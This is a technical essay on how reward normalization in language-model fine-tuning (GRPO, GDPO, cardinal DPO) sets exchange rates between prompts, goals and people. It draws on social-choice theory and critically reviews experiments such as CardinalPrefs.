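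They trained a 9-billion-parameter model to answer survey questions as a randomly chosen adult from a given country, with a reward designed to make its answers match the real distribution of opinion. With two responses per question, GRPO trained the model to give the majority's answer almost every time. Its squared error rose from 0.197 before training to 0.491 without the division by the standard deviation and 0.508 with it. With four responses per question, the error was 0.181 without the division and 0.207 with it. Their own method, which credits each response with its effect on the whole group's reward, reduced the error to 0.081 with two responses.

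The division is a minor factor here, and removing it would not solve the problem. The analysis applies to the win rates in *Pref-GRPO*, but not to an ordinary reward model that scores each response separately. The average win rate within a group is always one half, so no policy can raise the average reward. The method works only because GRPO rewards images for beating the others in their group.

### When the division helps

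Without the division, a few prompts can dominate training. If 31 prompts in a batch have a σ of 1 and one has a σ of 100, that one prompt accounts for 99.7% of the total squared advantage. This is desirable if the large spread reflects a lethal error in a response, but not if it comes from a strange score for an unusual poem. The division guarantees that the policy learns something from each of the 32 prompts and keeps step sizes predictable.

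Ge and Liang (2026) formalize this argument in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*. As the policy moves, the gradient changes faster on some prompts than on others, and they link this curvature to reward variance. Dividing by σ therefore shortens the steps where long ones would be risky. They prove that, under mild conditions, GRPO converges faster than the same method without the division. This speedup depends on the spread of rewards differing between prompts, and in their mathematics tests with 7-billion-parameter models, the normalization schemes were statistically indistinguishable. Faster convergence also doesn't settle which tradeoffs between prompts the policy should learn.

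A better reason for dividing by σ is that a reward model's scale may vary between prompts for reasons unrelated to response quality. Xie and colleagues' finding that similar-looking responses get weaker training updates suggests that this happens. If scores span 0.5 points for poems and 4 points for factual questions, but the quality of the responses varies equally in both, dividing by σ corrects the difference in scale. This works only if the reward model's errors vary in proportion to the scale, so that scores for poems are as reliable as scores for factual questions.

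If the errors stay the same size while the real differences vary, the division does the opposite of what it should. The table gives an example with an error of 0.3 on both prompts. If quality and error are both normally distributed, a developer gets the best estimate of true quality by multiplying each difference from the average by the factor in the last row.

| | Large real differences | Tiny real differences |
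|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of true quality | 1 | 0.05 |
| Standard deviation of the error | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| GRPO's multiplier, 1/σ | 0.96 | 3.29 |
| Multiplier for the best estimate | 0.92 | 0.03 |

On the second prompt, nearly all of the spread in rewards is error. GRPO multiplies that spread by more than three, although a careful developer would almost ignore it.

Li and colleagues conclude that the division helps when rewards are reliable and harms when they are noisy and tightly clustered. Their results fit the claim about noisy rewards, but reliable rewards aren't enough to make the division helpful. A perfect reward model could give 0, 0, 0 and 10 to the medical answers and 0, 0, 0 and 0.1 to the answers that differ by a comma, and the division would still erase the difference in importance. Dividing is right only if the scores order the responses reliably and the differences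 in spread between prompts are meaningless.

A developer can test the second condition by checking whether annotators choose "much better" more often on prompts with a larger σ. If they do, the spread carries information about preference strength. Dividing all the advantages in a batch by the same number would then control step size while preserving the relative spreads of the prompts.

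## Putting several people or several goals on one scale

Dividing by a standard deviation determines how much each prompt counts in GRPO, and it likewise determines how much each person or goal counts when a developer adds up rewards from different people or for different goals. Suppose Ann values response A at 0 and response B at 1, while Ben values A at 100 and B at 0. Adding these values gives 100 for A and 1 for B, so A wins. If the developer first divides each person's values by their standard deviation, which is 0.5 for Ann and 50 for Ben, each person prefers their favorite by 2 and the responses tie.

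Both procedures compute a weighted sum, w_Ann·u_Ann + w_Ben·u_Ben, and B wins only if Ann's weight is more than 100 times Ben's. The ratio of the weights is an exchange rate between the two people. Under plain addition, one of Ann's units counts as much as one of Ben's, and under normalization it counts as much as 100 of Ben's. A developer may normalize only to keep training stable, without noticing that this sets an exchange rate. The numbers alone don't determine which rate is right, because Ben may care 100 times as much as Ann or may just be using a scale from 0 to 100.

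### Harsanyi's weighted sum

The economist John Harsanyi proved that a consistent planner can hardly avoid such a sum. His theorem comes from *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955), and Mongin (1994) states it compactly. Suppose that each person's choices between gambles fit a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function, and so do the choices of a planner who decides for everyone. Suppose also that the planner is indifferent between two gambles whenever every person is. Then the planner's utility must be

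u = a₁u₁ + … + aₙuₙ + b.

The second condition means that the planner's utility depends only on the individual utilities. Mixing two gambles averages everyone's expected utility, including the planner's, in the same proportions. The planner's utility must therefore be a linear function of the individual utilities plus a constant, by the same argument as in the proof of the affine test.

The theorem does not determine the weights. In *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism*, Börgers and Choo (2017) point out that a planner could give almost no weight to people with "bad taste", or extra weight to a minority with unusual preferences. The weights could even be negative, unless the planner is required to prefer whatever everyone prefers. Harsanyi concluded that a rational person making such decisions must "act as if he made quantitative interpersonal comparisons of utility".

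Harsanyi also thought that people make these comparisons all the time, for example when they decide which friend would most enjoy a spare concert ticket. In *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (2008), he explains that only the units have to match, since adding a constant to one person's utilities changes every option's total by the same amount. He expects occasional significant mistakes, especially about people from very different cultures, but argues that a mistaken comparison can still be meaningful. He finds it hardest to compare utilities in cases where an outsider may have no way to judge someone's enjoyment, such as that of people who admire an esoteric form of abstract art.

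### Equal ranges or equal variances

Relative utilitarianism sets the weights by rescaling each person's utilities so that their worst option gets 0 and their best gets 1. It then adds the rescaled utilities. With only A and B, the two options still tie. But suppose there is also a compromise, C, which Ann values at 0.9 and Ben at 80. Ben's 80 becomes 0.8 after rescaling, so C totals 1.7 and beats A and B, which total 1 each. The rescaling removes any difference in how much Ann and Ben care overall, but it keeps how strongly each of them prefers one option to another, relative to the gap between their own best and worst options.

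Dhillon and Mertens (1999), in *Relative Utilitarianism*, derive this rule from weakened versions of the axioms behind Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem. The main change is to let social preferences respond to how intense people's preferences are. Börgers and Choo reach the same rule from three simpler axioms about the exchange rate between two people. The rate must depend only on those two people's preferences, which rules out a bonus for unusual minorities. It must not change when people change their minds only about redundant options, which everyone considers equivalent to some gamble over the others. And the planner must treat people symmetrically. Under these axioms, the rate between any two people's 0-to-1 scales must be 1. Börgers and Choo present the result as an account of what a planner's choices would reveal, and they do not argue that a planner ought to choose this way.

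A range depends only on the two most extreme values, so scaling by it can distort everything in between. Suppose Ann accepts 50 of 100 responses, which she values at 1, and rejects the other 50, which she values at 0. Ben puts one terrible response at 0, one superb response at 1 and the other 98 close to 0.5. Their ranges are equal, but in most of their disagreements Ann has a full point at stake and Ben has almost nothing. Even when one of the options is Ben's terrible response, Ann's full point outweighs his half point.

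Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, use cases like this to argue for equalizing variances instead. They write mainly about a person who is unsure which moral theory is true, but they think the arguments also apply to comparisons between people. Dividing by each person's standard deviation (0.5 for Ann, about 0.07 for Ben) puts Ann's two groups 2 apart and Ben's terrible response about 7 away from his ordinary ones. Ann's preferences still decide most cases, but Ben's decide those involving something he finds terrible.

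Their main argument starts from the principle that everyone should have equal say. They measure a person's say by how far that person's utilities are from the nearest set of equal utilities, because someone who values every option equally has no influence on the choice. If the utilities are plotted as coordinates on a graph, Ann's original values for A and B, (0, 1), lie 0.71 from the nearest such point, (0.5, 0.5), while Ben's, (100, 0), lie 70.7 from (50, 50). This distance is proportional to the standard deviation, so equal say requires equal variances.

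This argument for equal variances depends on measuring distance in a straight line. The same argument supports equal ranges if distance is the largest difference in any one coordinate, and equal average distances from the median if distance is the sum of the differences. A second argument is that only equal variances give everyone the same expected gain, in normalized units, from a tiny increase in their weight. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues recommend variance normalization only tentatively. A collaborator was more pessimistic in a forum post, *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, saying that the work had in a certain sense failed because it didn't find a clearly best method.

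### What if some people care more?

Equal say is misleading if people's preferences differ in strength. If option A would save Ben's life and option B would save Ann a minute, a tie between them is absurd. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues acknowledge a version of this objection, that some moral theories have higher stakes than others. They reply that normalization can be a rule of fairness and need not measure how strong preferences are. Such a rule stops a "utility monster", a person with enormously strong preferences, from deciding everything.

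This reply is somewhat persuasive when users must share one policy. It helps less if a developer wants to know how much people would benefit from a response, because then the description has to be accurate. The reply is also weak when applied to goals. The objection is that only people, not theories, can be treated unfairly. Likewise, nobody is wronged if correct formatting gets less weight than correct medical advice.

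Equalizing spreads also gives a nearly indifferent annotator, whose ratings differ by only 0.01, as much influence as everyone else, although those differences may be noise. Yet if the ratings were exactly equal, the annotator would have no influence.

Some of the harm depends on which options the developer uses to measure the spread. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues distinguish narrow methods, which normalize within each decision, from broad ones, which normalize across all the decisions a person might face. GRPO's division is narrow because it uses only the responses to one prompt. Narrow methods can't reflect that one decision matters more to a person than another. They can also produce cycles, because with only two options they give each person who has a preference the same stake, so the result is a majority vote. If Ann ranks the options A, B, C, Ben ranks them B, C, A, and Carla ranks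 them C, A, B, then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A.

A developer could divide each annotator's ratings by that annotator's standard deviation over many prompts. This would correct for some people using more of the rating scale than others, while preserving differences in how strongly each person feels about different prompts. But the annotators would need to rate similar mixes of prompts. If Ben rated only medical answers and Ann only limericks, the division would make medical errors look no more important than bad rhymes.

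### What pooled comparisons do

Developers usually pool everyone's choices and train one reward model on them, with no record of who chose what. Suppose that 51 people prefer response A by 1 unit each, and 49 prefer response B by 100 units each. On average, B is ahead by about 48.5 units per person. But if everyone always chooses their favorite, the 51 people with mild preferences outvote the 49 with strong ones, and A gets a Bradley-Terry lead of log(51/49), or about 0.04.

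The minority can win if people sometimes choose the option they like less. If each person follows their own Bradley-Terry curve, the 51 choose A only 73% of the time while the 49 choose B almost every time, so B gets about 63% of the votes. But if all the preferences were ten times as strong, both groups would almost always choose the option they prefer, and A would win again.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) defines "hidden context" as anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the reward model's input. In its example, a company trains a chatbot to advise students on college admissions. Most users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Training on their feedback makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which helps most users slightly but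 badly hurts the students who need the money.

They prove that a reward model trained on pooled choices ranks responses by their Borda count, the average share of votes a response gets against the alternatives. Suppose that the data cover every pair equally often, and let p(a, b) be the share of people who prefer a to b. Setting the derivative of the Bradley-Terry loss to zero gives, for every response a,

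Σ_b σ(r(a) − r(b)) = Σ_b p(a, b).

The left side is the same increasing function of r(a) for every response, so a response with a higher total share of votes must have a higher reward.

The Borda count is another way of normalizing people's utilities. When people choose without error, it equals the average percentile at which they place a response among all the responses. Pooling therefore replaces each person's utilities with ranks on a shared scale, where the distance between two responses depends on how many others lie between them. If 60 people rank three responses A, B, C and 40 rank them B, C, A, then A gets 60% of the votes against each rival. B gets 40% against A and 100% against C, for an average of 70%. B therefore has the highest reward even though most people prefer A, and A would be ahead if C were not in the data.

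Annotators can exploit this by lying. If the 60 people pretended to prefer C to B, B's average would fall to 40% and A would win. Using scores on a normalized scale doesn't remove the temptation to lie, since *Intertheoretic utility comparison* also notes that no such normalization is immune to lying unless one person dictates the result.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that pooled comparisons still rank responses by average utility if people's deviations from the average are independent and follow the same well-behaved distribution for every response. The Pell Grant example breaks this condition because opinions differ much more about the grant than about other content. They also prove that no algorithm can always recover the order of average utilities from such comparisons, however many it is given. But they caution that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could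 be dangerous too.

Hidden context also arises when developers pool data about different goals. Anthropic's early preference data contained one set of choices based on helpfulness and another based on harmlessness. In 2023, Siththaranjan and colleagues tested reward models on pairs of responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into giving harmful answers. A model trained only on harmlessness data preferred the harmful response in 3.7% of cases, one trained only on helpfulness data in 52.4%, and one trained on both in 25.1%.

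Their remedy was to predict a distribution of utilities for each response instead of a single number. Judging responses by the bottom 1% of that distribution instead of the average cut one model's rate from 32.1% to 13.4%, without changing how accurately it judged helpfulness. This rule also sets an exchange rate, since it lets a possible strong objection outweigh a good average.

### How much average utility a vote can lose

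Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the damage from pooling by its distortion. This is the highest average utility that any permitted policy could achieve, divided by the average utility of the trained policy, for the worst possible population of users. A distortion of 1 means that nothing is lost. They assume that every person's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and that each person chooses x over y with probability σ(k·(u(x) − u(y))). A larger k means more reliable choices. (They write β for k, but it has nothing to do with the KL penalty.)

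If each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

D = (k/2)·(1 + e^(−k))/(1 − e^(−k)),

when the number of possible responses is large. D is 1.08 when k is 1, 2.53 when k is 5, and 5.00 when k is 10.

The proof uses a minority with strong preferences. Let k be 5, and suppose that a fifth of users value response A at 1 and every other response at 0, while the rest value A at 0 and every other response at 0.1. The minority chooses A 99% of the time. The majority's preference is so weak that it chooses A 38% of the time, so A gets almost exactly half the votes against each other response. The other responses also split the votes evenly among themselves, so no algorithm can tell which response is A. Yet A's average utility is 0.20 and each other response's is 0.08, so the loss is a factor of 2.5.

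The table compares two training methods with this limit. Nash learning from human feedback skips the reward model and looks for a policy that no other permitted policy would beat in a vote.

| Method | Distortion with no KL limit | Distortion with a KL limit |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, one comparison per person | At least D | At least D |
| Nash learning | D | D |
| RLHF | More than D, at most D² | Can grow exponentially with k, or without bound |

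RLHF does so badly under a KL limit because a reward can depend mainly on comparisons with responses that the policy seldom gives. Suppose most comparisons are against response C, which the starting policy almost never produces, so the policy must effectively choose between A and B. Most people like A slightly, and only a tiny minority likes B. Most people also love C, so A rarely beats it, while B may do better against C because its few supporters like it so strongly. RLHF then gives B the higher reward and trains the policy to choose B over A. The distortion has no upper bound if the pairs in the data are sampled in certain uneven ways.

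These are worst cases, and a real population may be much easier to serve. The theory also assumes a common scale, because average utility has no meaning unless one person's 0.1 is worth the same as another's. It measures how much information about utilities on that scale is lost in votes, but it gives no method for constructing the scale.

Developers can avoid part of the problem by giving different people different responses. If a policy's input identifies the user as Ann or Ben, it can give B to Ann and A to Ben, with no exchange rate between them. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, developed a method that achieves the bound D for many overlapping groups of users at once. If nearly everyone in a group shares a favorite response that the policy is allowed to give, the group's distortion approaches 1. They tested the method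 on people's ratings of four coffees, training on one simulated comparison per person and measuring the result with held-out ratings. Distortion in the worst-off group averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning.

### Several goals in one reward

Goals need exchange rates too. Llama 2's formula mixed safety and helpfulness scores in their original units, and the log-sigmoid sum expressed each goal as a chance of beating a reference response. Developers who train with GRPO usually add up the rewards for every goal and normalize the total within each group. In January 2026, NVIDIA proposed an alternative, which Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) call GDPO. It normalizes each reward within the group before adding them:

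A_i = w₁·(r₁,ᵢ − mean(r₁))/std(r₁) + … + wₙ·(rₙ,ᵢ − mean(rₙ))/std(rₙ),

where r₁,ᵢ is response i's reward for the first goal and w₁ is that goal's weight. GDPO then normalizes these sums across the whole batch, so that adding goals doesn't enlarge the updates.

With two responses and two yes-or-no goals, GRPO gives the better response an advantage of 1 whether it meets one more goal than the other or two more. GDPO gives it 1 in the first case and 2 in the second, before the batch step. Liu and colleagues add that GDPO still gives a training signal when all the totals are equal but the responses meet different goals. In their example, two responses meet only the first goal and a third meets only the second. This doesn't support their claim if the goals have equal weights, because each response's two normalized rewards then cancel, as they should if the goals matter equally.

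They tested GDPO by training a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to call software tools. One reward, from −3 to 3, measured whether the call was correct, and the other was 1 for the right format and 0 otherwise. The table gives scores on the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard, averaged over five runs.

| Training | Average accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.88% | 4.74% |
| GRPO | 30.18% | 76.33% |
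| GRPO without the division | 29.26% | 0% |
| GDPO | 32.81% | 80.66% |

When the two rewards are simply added, replacing the worst possible call with a perfect one is worth 6 points, and correcting the format is worth 1. In a group of four that contains every combination of perfect or worst call and right or wrong format, GDPO makes each improvement worth 2, so a perfect call in the wrong format ties with the worst call in the right format. The value of a point also changes from group to group. If the calls scored 3 and 2.9 instead of 3 and −3, GDPO would still make the better ones worth 2 more, so a slight flaw could count as much as a completely wrong call.

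Liu and colleagues attribute the 0% to instability from removing the division, but the groups that teach formatting may have had too little influence without it. The division scales both rewards in a group equally, so it changes how much the group counts but not the 6-to-1 rate within it. If all four calls are equally good and two have the right format, the advantages without the division are ±0.5. If the formats are all the same and two calls are perfect while two are the worst possible, the advantages are ±3. With the division, GRPO makes them ±1 in both groups. A run without the division but with a format reward six times as large would test this explanation.

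The result is consistent with Li and colleagues' finding that removing the division improved chat responses. They used one noisy reward model, whose small spreads were often errors. In this experiment, a program checked the format, so small spreads carried a real signal. GDPO's higher scores show that it trained these two goals more reliably than the alternatives did. The experiment didn't test whether the goals deserve equal weight, because both scores rose together and the developer never had to give up one for the other.

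Liu and colleagues studied such a conflict in mathematics, with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. To make a 7-billion-parameter model put correctness first, they lowered the weight on length. Cutting it from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed how often the model exceeded the limit, and only 0.25 had a clear effect. They explain that the model tends to maximize the easier reward regardless of the weights.

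The normalization probably contributes. If all 16 answers in a group are correct and one is too long, GRPO gives that answer an advantage of −3.87 regardless of the weight on length, because the weight scales both the reward difference and the standard deviation that divides it. GDPO applies the weight after this division, so a weight of 0.5 halves the penalty to −1.94. That is still almost twice the penalty for a wrong answer in a group where half the answers are wrong.

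Rewarding a short answer only if it was also correct worked better. Under this rule, a wrong answer can never score higher than a correct one, however long the correct one is. With GDPO, accuracy on problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, but the share of answers over the limit rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. Whether the extra accuracy is worth the extra length depends on how much people mind long answers, which neither reward measures.

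## Asking people what an improvement is worth in money

A comparison records which response someone prefers but not how strongly, and rescaling the reward can't recover that information. Two theorems from 2025 show what developers can lose by training on comparisons alone. Asking annotators how much they would pay for the better response could supply the missing information, if the amounts they give reflect the strength of their preferences.

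### Two developers with identical labels

Whitfill and Slocum consider an algorithm that receives a set of possible models and any number of comparisons, each recording only which of two responses to a prompt is better. They prove that no such algorithm can choose the best model for every set of models and every preference that obeys the four axioms of expected utility.

The proof uses two models and two prompts. Model A gives the better answer to a medical question, and model B writes the better limerick. Two developers agree on both points and rank every other pair of responses alike. For the first developer, the medical improvement is worth 2 units and the limerick improvement 1, so she prefers model A. For the second, the values are reversed, so he prefers model B. Since the algorithm receives identical comparisons from both, it must return the same model, which will be the wrong one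 for one of them however many comparisons the algorithm gets.

The proof shows that an algorithm must fail for someone, but not how often or how badly. It also assumes noiseless labels. If the two developers made mistakes in the way the Bradley-Terry model assumes and answered each question many times, she would be more consistent about the medical question and he about the limerick, and an algorithm could tell them apart. Whitfill and Slocum reject this solution because agreement is a poor guide to importance and datasets rarely repeat a comparison.

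### How much unlimited comparisons can lose

*The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (Zhao, Dai and Awasthi, 2025) measures the possible loss. It assumes a developer can collect unlimited error-free comparisons and request new ones during training. It represents a pretrained model as a set of m "circuits", which are ways of answering that the model has already learned. Post-training only changes which circuit answers which query. The model converts each query into an internal representation and treats all queries with the same representation alike.

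They prove that for any pretrained model and any training algorithm, there is a utility function for which the best achievable average utility exceeds the algorithm's by a factor that grows at least as fast as √m. The result requires far more possible queries than circuits or representations, so that the model cannot learn to treat each query separately. It holds even if the circuits' utilities lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1 for every query.

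A simplified case shows where √m comes from. Suppose there are 100 circuits and the model cannot distinguish any of the queries, which fall into ten equal groups, each with a different favorite circuit. The trained model must use the same mixture of circuits for every query, so at least one group's favorite gets a probability of 10% or less. Comparisons don't show how strongly each group prefers its favorite. Suppose this group values its favorite at 1 and everything else at almost 0, while the other groups value every circuit at about 0.01. The trained model's average utility is then at most 0.019, but sending every query to this group's favorite would give 0.109, nearly six times as much. With 10,000 circuits and 100 groups, the factor is about 51.

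These are worst cases, like those of Gölz and colleagues, but they can arise from a single person's preferences, without disagreement between people. This is because the queries compete for the same circuits, much as voters compete over candidates.

Noise in people's choices doesn't necessarily help either. Zhao and colleagues also study people who choose the first response with probability u₁/(u₁ + u₂), where u₁ and u₂ are the utilities. This is the Bradley-Terry formula with the utilities as its positive scores, rather than as the logarithms of those scores. Multiplying all the utilities for one query by 100 leaves every choice probability unchanged, so repeating the query, however many times, can't reveal that it matters more. The possible loss then grows roughly in proportion to m.

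Zhao and colleagues give an example in which ordinary RLHF undervalues a compromise. Suppose circuit A is worth 1, 1 and 0 on three queries, circuit B is worth 0, 0 and 1, and circuit C, the compromise, is worth 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5. C has the highest total, 2.3, but the Borda count that pooled comparisons produce ranks A first. They suggest that backtracking, in which a model stops to recheck its reasoning, is a similar compromise. To test this, they had Gemini 2.0 Pro stand in for an annotator and compare pairs of correct answers. With standard instructions, it preferred the answer without backtracking 78% of the time on mathematics problems, against 22% for the answer with it, and 52% of the time on LiveBench questions, against 41%. Because both answers were always correct, the test excluded cases in which rechecking prevents a mistake. It shows that an annotator may dislike backtracking when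 the answer is correct either way, but not that a full set of comparisons would undervalue it.

Even a little cardinal information can help a lot. Zhao and colleagues cite a voting rule that needs only on the order of log²m cardinal questions to keep the loss below a fixed factor. A developer could, for example, ask annotators to flag especially bad responses or rate how strong some of their preferences are.

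*GOPO* (2026) also treats the sizes of learned rewards as unreliable, but it takes the opposite approach and trains the policy on rank order alone. This protects training from inaccurate reward sizes, but it can't distinguish between Whitfill and Slocum's two developers.

### Fitting rewards to amounts of money

Whitfill and Slocum ask annotators for their willingness to pay, the most they would spend to get the better response instead of the worse one. If w is the amount for moving from response y to response y′, the reward model minimizes the sum over all labeled pairs of

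(r(x, y′) − r(x, y) − w)².

A reward difference of 5 then means an improvement worth exactly five improvements of 1. An ordinary rating scale gives no such guarantee.

This method provably always finds the best available model, given enough data to cover every prompt and response. If an extra dollar is always worth the same to the annotator, w equals the true reward difference. Fitting these differences recovers the true reward up to a constant for each prompt, which the affine test allows.

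The assumption about dollars, which economists call quasi-linear utility, is strong. Because the reward must also represent choices between gambles, the assumption implies that the annotator is indifferent between $50 for certain and an even chance of $100 or nothing. A developer could also check whether someone who would pay $3 to replace a bad answer with a fair one, and $4 to replace the fair one with a good one, would pay $7 to go straight from bad to good, as the assumption implies.

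The version without a reward model, cardinal DPO, minimizes (β·h − w)², where h is again how much training has raised the log-odds of the better response against the worse one. IPO uses the same loss with 1/2 in place of w on every pair, so cardinal DPO can be read as IPO with a target that depends on the strength of the preference.

### The CardinalPrefs dataset

The resulting dataset, CardinalPrefs, contains over 25,000 judgments from five annotators, a mix of undergraduates and experienced freelancers. The responses they judged came from Anthropic's early preference data and from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare models. Annotators were asked to rank the responses and type the most they would pay for the improvement, though no money changed hands. They reported that each item took roughly 6–10% longer than a plain comparison.

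Two examples suggest that the amounts at least partly reflect the size of the improvement. An annotator gave 6.34 for replacing the spreadsheet error "#NAME?" with a proper answer about data structures, and 0.13 for replacing an acceptable definition of the nuclear family with a more formal and informative one.

Whitfill and Slocum also present the distribution of amounts as evidence against the Bradley-Terry model, because it is more sharply peaked than a logistic curve and has thinner tails. This misreads the model, which assumes a logistic distribution for the noise in people's judgments of a single pair. It makes no prediction about how the true differences vary across pairs, which depends mostly on which responses the researchers selected.

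### Three experiments

In the first experiment, annotators compared two models that differed on only three prompts. They judged the responses to each prompt, stated how much money the improvements were worth to them, and then said which model they preferred overall. DPO and cardinal DPO each learned a single number, the weight on one model in a mixture of the two. A method succeeded if it put more weight on a model that the annotator liked at least as much as the other.

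Cardinal DPO succeeded in 90.27% of 401 cases and DPO in 83.29%. The methods disagreed in only 48 cases, of which cardinal DPO succeeded in 91.67% and DPO in 33.33%. These rates add up to more than 100% because a tie counts as a success for both. It follows that there were 12 ties, 32 cases in which only cardinal DPO was right, and 4 in which only DPO was.

With one fixed response per model and prompt, DPO favors the model that wins more prompts, while cardinal DPO favors the one whose wins add up to more money. The result is good evidence that adding amounts predicts overall judgments better than counting wins does. But the amounts may not measure anything beyond those judgments, since the people making them could add up the amounts they had just typed. The researchers also piloted several designs and expanded this one after it gave promising results, which probably exaggerates the difference.

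The second experiment replaced people with a reward model. For pairs from the UltraFeedback dataset, cardinal DPO received the exact difference between the two rewards, while DPO received only its sign. Both trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. Cardinal DPO raised the average reward 50% more than DPO did, and most of its advantage came from pairs with large differences. It also did better after 2,000 steps than DPO did after 14,000.

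Whitfill and Slocum conclude that cardinal labels would be worth collecting even if a developer could afford only a tenth as many. The figures support this only down to about a seventh as many, and only for labels without errors. The experiment shows that magnitudes help when they are exactly right and the evaluation uses the same ones, but it can't show whether people can supply them.

The third experiment used the same training procedure with the human labels from CardinalPrefs. The first five rows of the table give the share of held-out pairs on which the trained model favored the response annotators preferred. Claude 3.7 Sonnet rated the importance of each improvement and classified it as substance or style.

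| Measure | DPO | Cardinal DPO |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Weighted by willingness to pay | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Weighted by importance | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Improvements in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Improvements in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard | 3.8% | 5.9% |

As the theory predicts, Cardinal DPO loses accuracy on style and gains some on substance. But both models scored below 50% on substance, which is worse than guessing. On Arena-Hard, which has 500 prompts, the gap is about ten wins. Whitfill and Slocum give no sample sizes for the other rows, but both style figures are whole ninths (six and five), so the style difference could be as small as one pair out of nine. On TruthfulQA, MMLU and AGIEval, which test knowledge and reasoning, the two methods differed by less than half a point.

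Cardinal DPO stayed ahead on the weighted measure in repeat runs with other KL penalties, but its lead was 28 points with β = 0.01, 4 with β = 0.1 and 5 with β = 0.25. With β = 0.25, both methods favored the preferred response on only 34% of pairs. Such erratic results suggest a small test set or unstable training.

Cardinal DPO changes the loss as well as the labels. DPO's loss keeps falling as the difference grows, while cardinal DPO's squared error sets a target for the difference and penalizes overshooting it. Some of the gain in the second and third experiments may come from the change in loss alone. Running IPO on the same pairs would separate the two explanations, because IPO uses the squared error but has no information about preference strength.

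### Does lower squared error mean more information?

Cardinal DPO has 55.92% lower squared error on held-out amounts, which is the main evidence that the amounts contain information missing from choices. At least part of this gap, and possibly all of it, comes from units.

Suppose that the order of the two responses is random, so the amounts average zero, and rescale them to a standard deviation of 1. If DPO's reward differences have a standard deviation of s and a correlation of ρ with the amounts, their average squared error is

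1 + s² − 2ρs.

A model trained to minimize squared error learns to shrink uncertain predictions. If its predictions have a correlation of ρ with the amounts, its error is 1 − ρ². When ρ is 0.3 for both models, the cardinal model's error is 0.91. DPO's error is 1.40 if its differences have the same spread as the amounts, so the cardinal model's error is 35% lower even though its predictions are no more correlated with the amounts. If DPO's differences are 37% more spread out than the amounts, the cardinal model's error is 56% lower.

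Whitfill and Slocum's rescaling of the amounts should keep s from being very far from 1. But matching the spread isn't enough, as the 35% gap shows. A fair comparison would multiply DPO's reward differences by the single number that best fits the amounts on separate data. Until someone does that, we can't tell from the 55.92% figure how much the amounts add.

### Five annotators and five multipliers

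Whitfill and Slocum propose dividing each annotator's amounts by that annotator's standard deviation before training. They justify this with the affine test, but that test covers one reward function with one multiplier. Using a different multiplier for each of five people determines how much a given amount of money from one person counts relative to the same amount from another.

The division is sensible if annotators differ only in how careful they are with money. But each training pair had only one annotator, so the division also requires annotators to judge similar mixes of prompts. Assigning prompts at random would largely ensure this, since each annotator would see thousands of pairs. Any remaining differences in spread would come from the annotators themselves, and variance normalization removes those differences for the sake of fairness instead of measuring them.

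The division also weakens a reason for using money. Whitfill and Slocum argue that dollars give different annotators a natural common scale, but after the division an annotator's dollar no longer has a fixed value. Some annotators' labels were never in dollars. The researchers also tried setting a reference improvement to 1 and asking for other values relative to it, and they kept both kinds of label in the dataset.

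Whitfill and Slocum take the relevant preference to be the developer's own, so fairness isn't the goal. On that view, annotators' answers are more like measurements that need calibrating. The developer should have annotators judge some of the same pairs, then choose multipliers that make their answers match. The researchers had a small set of such pairs and found about 67% agreement. They also paid bonuses for agreement, which encourages annotators to guess what others will say.

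### Would people pay what they say?

Whitfill and Slocum defend asking about hypothetical payments by citing *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation*, in which Murphy, Allen and colleagues compared stated with actual payments in 28 studies. The median ratio of stated to actual payment was 1.35, which is fairly reassuring, but a few very large ratios raised the mean to 2.60.

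Murphy and colleagues found that people overstate what they would pay by a larger ratio as the amount grows. In their simplest model, people who say $10 would actually pay about $10, those who say $21.50 would pay about two-thirds of it, and those who say $32.50 would pay half. A constant ratio would be harmless because it would multiply every reward by the same number, but a growing one can reverse a tradeoff. Suppose an annotator says that model A's one improvement is worth $32.50 and that model B's two improvements are worth $10 each. A is ahead by $12.50 in stated amounts, but B is ahead by almost $4 in actual payments. The pattern comes from comparing studies of different goods, so it may not describe one person's answers about chatbots. The bias could also be small if the stated amounts are only a few dollars, as the examples from CardinalPrefs might suggest.

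Schmidt and Bijmolt (2020), in *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods*, cover 77 studies and find that people overstate what they would pay by 21% on average, and again by more for more valuable products. They had expected this because a budget limits what people actually spend, but not the amounts they state. Their results also support asking for amounts directly, because methods that infer willingness to pay from choices among products produced larger overstatements, even though many marketing researchers consider those methods more realistic.

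Fitzgerald (2026) explains in *Identifying the impact of hypothetical stakes on experimental outcomes and treatment effects* that the average effect of using imaginary money does not reveal its effect on the difference between two conditions. When he reanalyzed three experiments, the two effects sometimes had opposite signs. This matters for training because a reward model learns from how amounts differ between improvements. If annotators exaggerate what they would pay for accuracy more than what they would pay for style, training will overvalue accuracy, even if the average exaggeration is zero. To check for this, a developer would need to collect real and imaginary payments for both kinds of improvement.

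Real payments have a different flaw, because what people can pay depends on what they have. Suppose someone with M dollars values money by its logarithm, so that each extra dollar matters less the more they own. For an improvement worth v, the most they would pay is the w that solves log(M) − log(M − w) = v, which gives

w = M·(1 − exp(−v)).

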